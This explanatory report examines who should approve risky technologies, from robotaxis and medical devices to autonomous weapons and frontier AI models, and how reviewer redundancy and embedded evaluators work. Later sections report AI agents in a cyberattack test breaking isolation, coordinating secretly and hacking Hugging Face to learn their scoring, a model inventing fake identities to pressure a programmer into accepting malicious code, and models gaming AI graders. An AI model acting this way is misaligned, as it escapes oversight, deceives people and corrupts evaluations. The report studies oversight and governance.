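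Koopman and Widen argue that a total death count treats every death as interchangeable, whereas people object when a new danger falls on an already vulnerable group, such as children or road workers. If the company could remove that danger at reasonable cost, a good average does not justify leaving it in place. Nobody knows the average early in a deployment, either. Americans suffer about one road death per 74 million miles driven, while the robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each when Koopman and Widen were writing.

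The total can also hide the software's effect on safety. Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car that is 10 per cent safer than the average car on the road, entirely because it has automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car with the same brakes would be safer still, so the self-driving software reduces safety even though the car is safer than older ones.

When NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, looks for a defect in how a car behaves, it has not traditionally asked whether the car is safer overall. For example, Koopman and Widen mention in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) a recall of driver-assistance software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

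The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. In 2017, Kalra and Groves, at the research organisation RAND, modelled many possible futures for driverless cars. In most of them, allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Keeping things as they are isn't neutral, because pedestrians already bear risks from human drivers that they never agreed to.

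This is a strong reply to anyone who wants perfection. It is much weaker against a demand to fix a known danger to one group, because the fix might take only a few weeks. RAND's model counts lives without distinguishing between groups of people, so it doesn't address the complaint about pedestrians.

Waymo's crash record so far gives little sign that the company has shifted risk in this way. Its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars were in 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have been. The figures are the company's own, but they are the right kind of evidence because they compare risk for one group at a time. They don't cover harm to patients whose ambulances arrive late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation which found that the cars may reduce many of the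 risks of human driving while disrupting emergency crews.

Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the fire department's eventual 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district of San Francisco. The district also has some of the city's busiest fire crews, so this share alone doesn't prove that the cars behaved worse there. But delays there affect people who need ambulances more often than most, which a citywide average would not show.

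### How patients' preferences reached the FDA

Patients with a serious condition may accept risks that a healthy regulator would refuse. To measure how much risk they would accept, researchers working with the FDA surveyed 540 American adults with obesity and published the results in 2015. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly chose between two imaginary weight-loss devices. One device might bring more weight loss but carry a small chance of death, while the other might be safer but less effective. The devices also varied in how long the weight loss lasted, the type of operation required and how the person would have to eat.

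Respondents chose between devices, so they didn't have to put a number on the value of life. If they were evenly split between a safe device that removes 10 per cent of their weight and a riskier one that removes 15 per cent but kills one user in 1,000, the extra 5 per cent would be worth a one in 1,000 risk of death to the typical respondent. From many such choices, the researchers could estimate how much weight loss people would want for any given risk. A relatively risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01 per cent chance of death to lose about 10 per cent of body weight for five years.

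The FDA used the survey in January 2015, when it approved the Maestro, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, people with a working implant had lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight after a year than people with an inactive one, short of the 10-point target. An advisory panel narrowly voted that the device wasn't effective but also voted that its benefits outweighed its risks. In its decision, the FDA cited the survey's finding that some patients would accept the risks for that much weight loss.

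Hypothetical choices are an imperfect guide to what people do when they face surgery. Surveying patients about an implant's risks is still useful, because a patient who dislikes the odds can refuse the implant. But if 70 per cent of a city's residents would accept the risk from driverless cars, the other 30 per cent have to live with it too.

The FDA also has a standing committee made up only of patients, carers and their advocates. According to FDA's *Patient Engagement Advisory Committee* (2021), a transcript of one meeting, the committee advises on topics such as trial design and how to study patients' preferences, and it discussed artificial intelligence in 2020. Patients can therefore influence which questions a study addresses, whereas device panels, on which patients have no vote, see only the results.

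Patients' influence can go too far. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* describes the FDA's approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys. Advisers voted seven to three against the drug because the evidence of benefit was poor. Hundreds of patients and supporters had come to the meeting, and the head of the FDA's drug centre approved the drug despite objections from the agency's own scientists. The families were entitled to say that a small chance of benefit was worth taking, but their testimony couldn't establish whether the drug offered that chance, which required a trial. In the Maestro case, by contrast, the trial had measured the benefit, and patients helped decide whether it was large enough.

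### A lay seat on an ethics committee

Research ethics committees have included laypeople for decades. American rules require each committee to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. One person can fill both roles.

The evidence on what these members contribute is modest. In interviews that Sengupta and Lo published in 2003, many said that making consent forms understandable was an important part of their job, and some said that scientists had treated them disrespectfully. Lidz and colleagues later recorded committee meetings and found that community members played a smaller part in reviews than their colleagues did.

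Even consent forms have often remained hard to read. Paasche-Orlow and colleagues looked at template wording on American medical schools' websites in 2003. All 61 schools that had set a readability standard had to have a lay member on their committee, but only five met their own standard. The average template needed almost three more years of schooling than the school's standard allowed.

A lone layperson among professors will often hesitate to admit that a sentence in a consent form makes no sense. A committee would probably learn more by asking ten prospective volunteers to read the form and explain it back, as usability testers do with an infusion pump. The lay member could then insist that the researchers fix what the volunteers misunderstood.

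### Who can speak for civilians in a war?

An army can't ask the people near a future target whether they accept its weapon, because it may not know who they will be and asking could reveal its plans. Yet these people bear the gravest risk of anyone in the three fields, and they may have information the army needs.

In Kabul in August 2021, American analysts followed Zemari Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours. They thought he was loading it with explosives and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation and had probably been loading water containers. People controlled this strike, but an autonomous weapon could make the same mistake if its designers didn't learn from local people, such as Ahmadi's neighbours, what an ordinary day looks like where it will operate.

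Several groups could stand in for such civilians, all imperfectly. Their government could represent them, but it may be the enemy or may be attacking them. Refugees and survivors of earlier strikes know daily life there, though their information can be out of date. The International Committee of the Red Cross works with victims on all sides, and in 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Opinion polls are less helpful. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, 61 per cent of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but most of them lived far from any war.

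None of these groups can consent on a civilian's behalf, but they can describe how people live and argue for their rights. A reasonable arrangement would be an independent advocate with security clearance, who sees the test results, consults people from the region and can hold up approval until officials answer specific objections in writing. The advocate shouldn't work for the commander who wants the weapon. NASA has a similar conflict of interest, because the head of the agency represents the public but also wants the launch to go ahead. Under the Pentagon's 2023 rules, an independent advocate couldn't join the working group that advises on these weapons.

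### Letting the public write rules for AI

AI companies began to experiment with public input in 2023. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

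Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two did about equally well at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. Both were research models, but Anthropic did add one of the public's principles, about respecting disabled people's needs, to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in 2024.

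In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, the company clarified some passages and rejected other changes. For example, it kept its restrictions on political messages tailored to individuals because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. The survey led to changes in the written rules, but it is harder to tell how much those changes altered the models.

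Anthropic sought comments from outside experts on the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. Experts can improve a document, but they have no better claim than anyone else to speak for the public.

In all these cases, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. This is ordinary consultation, which can be useful. But the participants could not refuse a model or delay its release, so the exercises did little to satisfy people's claim to a say over the risks that AI companies impose on them.

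### Do laypeople know enough?

Laypeople can contribute to an approval without understanding the technology if the question suits them. A firefighter needs no knowledge of neural networks to see that a car has stopped on a hose. Laypeople can also handle difficult trade-offs if they have time. In 2019, researchers in England asked two citizens' juries, each with 18 members, whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. After several days with expert witnesses, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy in diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, but explanations in hiring and criminal justice. Their answer was more careful than many general statements of AI principles. Critics of public involvement are right that laypeople's lack of technical knowledge matters for rare failures and for statistics, as San Francisco's crash rate showed.

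Deciding which laypeople to ask is harder. Waymo's application in San Francisco drew 38 letters of support, including letters from the American Council of the Blind, United Spinal Association and a toy charity connected with the city's firefighters. A blind person who could now travel alone has as much at stake as a resident stuck behind a stalled car. Organised groups may also depend financially on the companies seeking approval. A 2017 study of 104 large American patient organisations found that at least 83 per cent took money from makers of drugs or medical devices.

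A random sample avoids that problem but can miss the people most at risk. A group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the population would have about two members in a sample of 1,000. Regulators should therefore use random samples to learn what the public values, and also seek out small groups that might suffer unusual harm. If one deaf-blind pedestrian can't detect a silent car, the hazard is real even if the other 999 people have no complaint.

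Consultation can also have little effect. At FDA device panels, voting members rarely questioned the patients who spoke, and six and a half hours of testimony in San Francisco added no limits to Waymo's permit. Regulators can give a hearing more influence by holding it before they draft the decision, and by answering each specific hazard with a fix, a test or a reason for doing nothing. Giving people a narrow power they can use quickly also helps. For example, California's emergency officials can now clear driverless cars from a street without proving that the whole fleet is unsafe.

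A good rule would let a representative who doesn't answer to the developer block approval if a demonstrated hazard falls on people who can't avoid it. The block would last until somebody removes the hazard or shows that it is no worse than the hazards those people already face. A veto for every affected person would go too far, because one resident could then take away a blind neighbour's transport.

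Laypeople are most reliable at catching harms they experience often and can describe, especially ones nobody else records, such as blocked streets, side effects and incomprehensible forms. They are also the best source on what they value, as long as a fair sample of them is asked clear questions. They can't tell from experience how often a rare failure will happen. A lack of complaints also proves little, because someone whose ambulance came too late may never learn that a driverless car delayed it.

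## How much safer is an approval that needs several reviewers?

A second reviewer makes an approval safer only by catching faults that the first missed. Suppose two engineers separately review a hospital's delivery robot, and each misses 20 per cent of its faults. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20 per cent of the faults the first missed, so together they miss 4 per cent of all the faults.

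Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the robot's faults are hard to find and half are easy, and each engineer misses 38 per cent of the hard ones and 2 per cent of the easy ones. Each still misses 20 per cent overall, but about 7.2 per cent of the faults now get past both, nearly twice the 4 per cent that would if their misses were independent.

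Suppose a porter replaces the second engineer. The faults that are hard for the engineer are easy for the porter, and vice versa. The porter also misses 20 per cent of faults overall, but every fault is easy for one of them, so both miss only about 0.8 per cent (2 per cent of 38 per cent). That is slightly better than four engineers, who would miss about 1 per cent.

The porter doesn't have to be a good reviewer to be useful. If he misses 78 per cent of the faults that are easy for the engineer, he misses 40 per cent of faults overall, twice as many as a second engineer would. But he and the first engineer both miss only about 1.2 per cent.

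For two reviewers of the same kind, the share of faults that escapes both is

m² + v

where m is the average chance of missing a fault and v is the variance, a measure of how much that chance differs between faults. For the two engineers, this gives 0.20² + 0.18² = 0.0724. A variance is never negative, so on average two reviewers of the same kind can't do better than independent ones. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985) for programmers who separately write the same program.

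Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that develop programs in different ways. They replaced the variance with a covariance, which is negative if what is hard for one team is easy for the other. For the engineer and the porter, this gives 0.20² − 0.18² = 0.0076. Reviewers look for faults, and *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* applies closely related mathematics to ways of finding them.

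### 27 versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Some engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

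The versions were very reliable, failing about 0.07 per cent of the tests on average, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the tests, more than one version failed. That is about ten times as many as there would have been if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined why programs written by different students failed on the same inputs. Some students made equivalent mistakes because parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. Others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The researchers doubted that a minor change, such as having the students use different programming languages, would have helped much. Likewise, two safety engineers from different companies may have the same blind spots if they learned the same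 methods.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only whether failures are independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that several versions are still more reliable than one, but no agreement about how much more.

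That uncertainty matters when a developer multiplies two small probabilities in a safety case. Two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. But it would take more than a billion hours of testing to show that they fail together so rarely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such high levels of reliability. So an assessor shouldn't accept the multiplied figure without some other reason to believe it.

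### Estimating what everyone missed

We can estimate how many faults two reviewers both missed from the overlap between their lists. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found. If she found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

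The two English hospital teams that analysed antibiotic treatment each listed 50 possible failures, and 17 were on both lists. This method would put the total at about 147, including 64 that neither team listed.

The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 faults and the two engineers find 80 each on average, with about 67 found by both. Those figures suggest a total of 95, with about 2 still to find, but about 7 remain. For the engineer and the porter, the estimate is too high, because they find fewer of the same faults than independent reviewers would.

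If two similar reviewers list nearly the same faults, they may have found almost all of them, or they may both be unable to see the rest. A regulator could check by asking someone with a different background to do the same review, and by planting some faults that are hard for the first two to find.

### The price of a veto

Giving every reviewer a veto also multiplies mistaken refusals. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe systems and wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and that all these mistakes are independent:

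| Rule | Safe systems refused | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, either can veto | 19% | 4% |
| Four reviewers, any one can veto | 34% | 0.16% |
| Four reviewers, two objections needed to block | 5% | 2.7% |

Suppose 10 of 100 systems up for approval are unsafe. Going from two reviewers who can each veto a system to four would stop about 0.4 more unsafe systems and refuse about 14 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe system is at least 36 times as bad as refusing a safe one, which may well be true for an autonomous weapon but probably isn't for a food delivery robot.

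Requiring two objections from a group of four can lead to fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than giving two reviewers a veto each. This assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to notice a fault. If only one of the four can see a problem, nobody will second the objection, and the approval will go through.

A majority vote has a similar weakness. If each of three reviewers has a 70 per cent chance of missing a particular fault, the majority misses it 78 per cent of the time, so one reviewer working alone would do better. If any of the three could stop the approval, they would miss it only 34 per cent of the time.

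Checking the objections is a better way to reduce mistaken refusals. If checks overturned three-quarters of the mistaken objections and none of the correct ones, four vetoes would block about 10 per cent of safe systems instead of 34 per cent. An objection is easiest to check when others can reproduce the problem, such as an infusion pump giving the wrong dose when a particular number is entered.

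### When each reviewer relies on the other

The arithmetic so far assumes that people review as carefully with a partner as they do alone. But people can do less when somebody else could act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If sharing the work made each engineer miss 45 per cent of faults instead of 20, about 20 per cent would escape both even if their misses were independent. The hospital would be paying for two reviewers but would be no better protected than with one engineer working alone.

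Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient gets it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which there were 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse therefore seems to have prevented only about 29 per cent of the errors that got past one nurse. The researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

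*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30 per cent. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks lead to fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review did not establish whether the nurses checked independently.

In practice, reviewers can easily fail to check independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that some nurses verify a medicine separately while others confirm what a colleague has already told them, though the form has two signatures either way. A nurse who hears "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" is more likely to see five millilitres. Nurses also find it hard to do the check properly when they are busy, keep being interrupted, or have no second nurse available.

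Fewer checks can work better. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation detected errors more effectively than double-checking every drug. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result fits another case, in which programmers who had to approve dozens of commands from an AI agent gradually stopped refusing dangerous ones.

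The same problem can affect people who work much further from the patient or the machine. When three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon, each may assume that another has read the test results. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety work without reading the manufacturer's reports, so the extra signature gave people confidence without adding a check.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

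AI agents can share responsibility badly too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. Each had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

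With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, the team's software caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's safety when working alone is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a team of its copies.

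The researchers used another AI model to search the agents' records for reasons. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These three differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for dangers in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety requirements document and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code.

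Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents building software, not approving it, and used models from only one company. Still, the results suggest that an approval process should give one person the job of reviewing the whole system and the power to act on what they find. The other reviewers are still needed because they may see faults that this person can't, but this person can make sure someone is responsible for dealing with each fault.

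### Does an AI reviewer find different faults?

AI could make extra reviewers very cheap. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that AI can write them cheaply. But ten copies of one model have the same training, so they may miss the same faults even more often than ten engineers would. An AI reviewer is most useful if it finds faults that the human reviewers miss.

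The best evidence that a serious weakness can get past several reviewers comes from HAWK, a method for proving that a digital message is genuine. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an American standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when the AI model Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

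The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but doubling the key size to restore their strength would make HAWK too inefficient to compete. Its designers withdrew it.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of HAWK's designers, Leo Ducas, saying that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". A person reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also points out that the attack used well-known tools, but applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. The attack on HAWK is therefore good evidence that AI can find flaws busy experts overlook, but weaker evidence that it can find flaws they couldn't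 find themselves.

Copies of a model don't always miss the same things. When two AI workers considered the key idea behind the HAWK attack, one rejected it as infeasible, but the other worked out how to use it and eventually convinced the first. In a separate project on the encryption standard AES, however, Claude repeatedly gave up because it considered progress impossible, until a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. If all the copies share a false belief, they could all miss the same problem, however many of them review it.

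Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands offers a rare measure of how often people and AI miss the same ones. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. Human testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed. So the commands that got past the AI were also harder for people to recognise. The numbers are small, and the testers were paid participants rather than safety specialists, but the results don't support the idea that people and AI each catch what the other misses.

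### Can AI judge which safety work is good?

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weakened version of the scheme. Much of an approval depends on judgements that are harder to check, such as whether a proposed test would reveal a serious danger. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to predict experienced researchers' preferences between two proposals for AI safety research.

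The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. Researchers who had not helped set the answers would agree with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the others were statistically no better than chance. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals were in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this.

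The lowest-scoring model got about 41 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a score that low could be due to chance, but it doesn't justify letting the model approve anything.

The human score should also be treated with some caution. Ten researchers rated the proposals, and at first they agreed only 53 per cent of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Some disagreements came from one person misreading the text. After the discussions, agreement with researchers outside the pair stayed near 50 per cent overall, but rose to 68 per cent for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. The 77 per cent applies to pairs of proposals where one also scored much higher than the other. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

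Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead reviewers to copy the most confident person. Reviewers should therefore write down their own judgements before they talk, as these researchers did, and keep the first version so that others can see who changed their mind and why.

AI reviewers are especially risky when they judge work by AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If one model writes a safety case and a similar model reviews it, the second may favor the argument for the same reasons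 the first produced it.

A developer who wants to count an AI as an extra reviewer should have to show what it adds. The test could use old safety cases containing faults that human reviewers missed and that were discovered later, provided the AI had not seen those faults in training. If the AI finds 30 per cent of them, it is worth having, even if its overall score is lower than the human reviewers'. If it finds only faults that people had already reported, it may save them time, but it does not make the approval safer.

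## Who decides today whether an advanced AI system may be used?

No American or European law requires an official to approve an advanced AI model before a company releases it. The company's leaders decide, as American carmakers do for their vehicles. Since 2023, the largest AI developers have published rules for making that decision. In late 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside reviewers work inside their companies.

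### Who signs inside each company

Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, employees write a Risk Report every few months describing what the company's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and what reduces that risk. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether to go ahead. They share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose most of the board. If the board disagreed, it could replace the chief executive.

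Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, employees test models for dangerous abilities and report on the results and the safeguards. The company's leaders appoint employees to a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides and accepts the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a release.

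The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", such as the ability to substantially help with a cyberattack. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The framework doesn't specify which body decides about a particular model or who could overrule it. Even the six outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case for Gemini couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release.

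In all three companies, the people who accept the risk also want the model to succeed. NASA's project managers have the same conflict, but specialists must agree with them or the decision goes up a level. OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has a stronger position because the officer shares the decision, but the current officer, Sam McCandlish, also co-founded the company.

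The companies can rewrite these rules, too. In its February revision, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training a model if it could not make the model safe enough in time. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is how closely an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Nobody outside Anthropic could have prevented the revision or required the delay.

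### Use before release

A company's employees usually use a new model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor long before customers can buy it. An approval required only for release doesn't cover this internal use.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to isolate them, but they broke out by exploiting an unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

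Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the finished model at release could have caught this incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many dangers depend as much on the AI company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors every agent. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't examine those procedures.

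A safety test is also a use of the model, so somebody has to approve its conditions. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests. It found records suggesting that its models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In a later case, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had invented fake identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports.

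The frameworks differ in how they cover internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches "critical", its highest risk level. DeepMind's extends safety cases to large-scale internal use for certain abilities, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models that only its staff can use.

Companies also rely on automatic monitors to catch agents that misbehave. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking these monitors and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since reported fixing the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

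### Outside reviewers in the office

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but an embedded evaluator can also study training and internal use.

METR had already tried a broader review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report included only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

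In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" on a continuing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team has six members, with company computers and desks. OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November, but on narrower terms:

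| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk team | Its conclusions, without a veto; Anthropic can redact (black out) some evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, during training, tests and internal use | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
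| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

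Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes six weeks of work from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more, and Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the unredacted report.

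That last arrangement is valuable because the committee can halt a release. But the danger that made embedding seem necessary arose in an internal model. Transluce may examine at least one such model but can't publish results about it, so the public will learn less.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments at either company, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

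Six evaluators from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

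Critics were disappointed all the same. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four teams seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Transluce itself warns that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

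None of these evaluators signs off on a model's release. The published terms let them examine evidence, question staff, publish findings and appeal against restrictions, but don't let them veto a release. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have the backing of a government agency that can order the bank to change. If METR thought a model was too dangerous, it could publish a warning, but Anthropic could still release the model.

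### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first long assessment from inside Anthropic examined whether AI is speeding up AI development. This matters for approval because faster development leaves less time to review each model before the next one arrives.

Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

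METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In its main analysis, a combined score from many tests was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

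Staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls, reporting on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give these reports little weight, because a programmer may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week and then wait just as long as before for the computers to run it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

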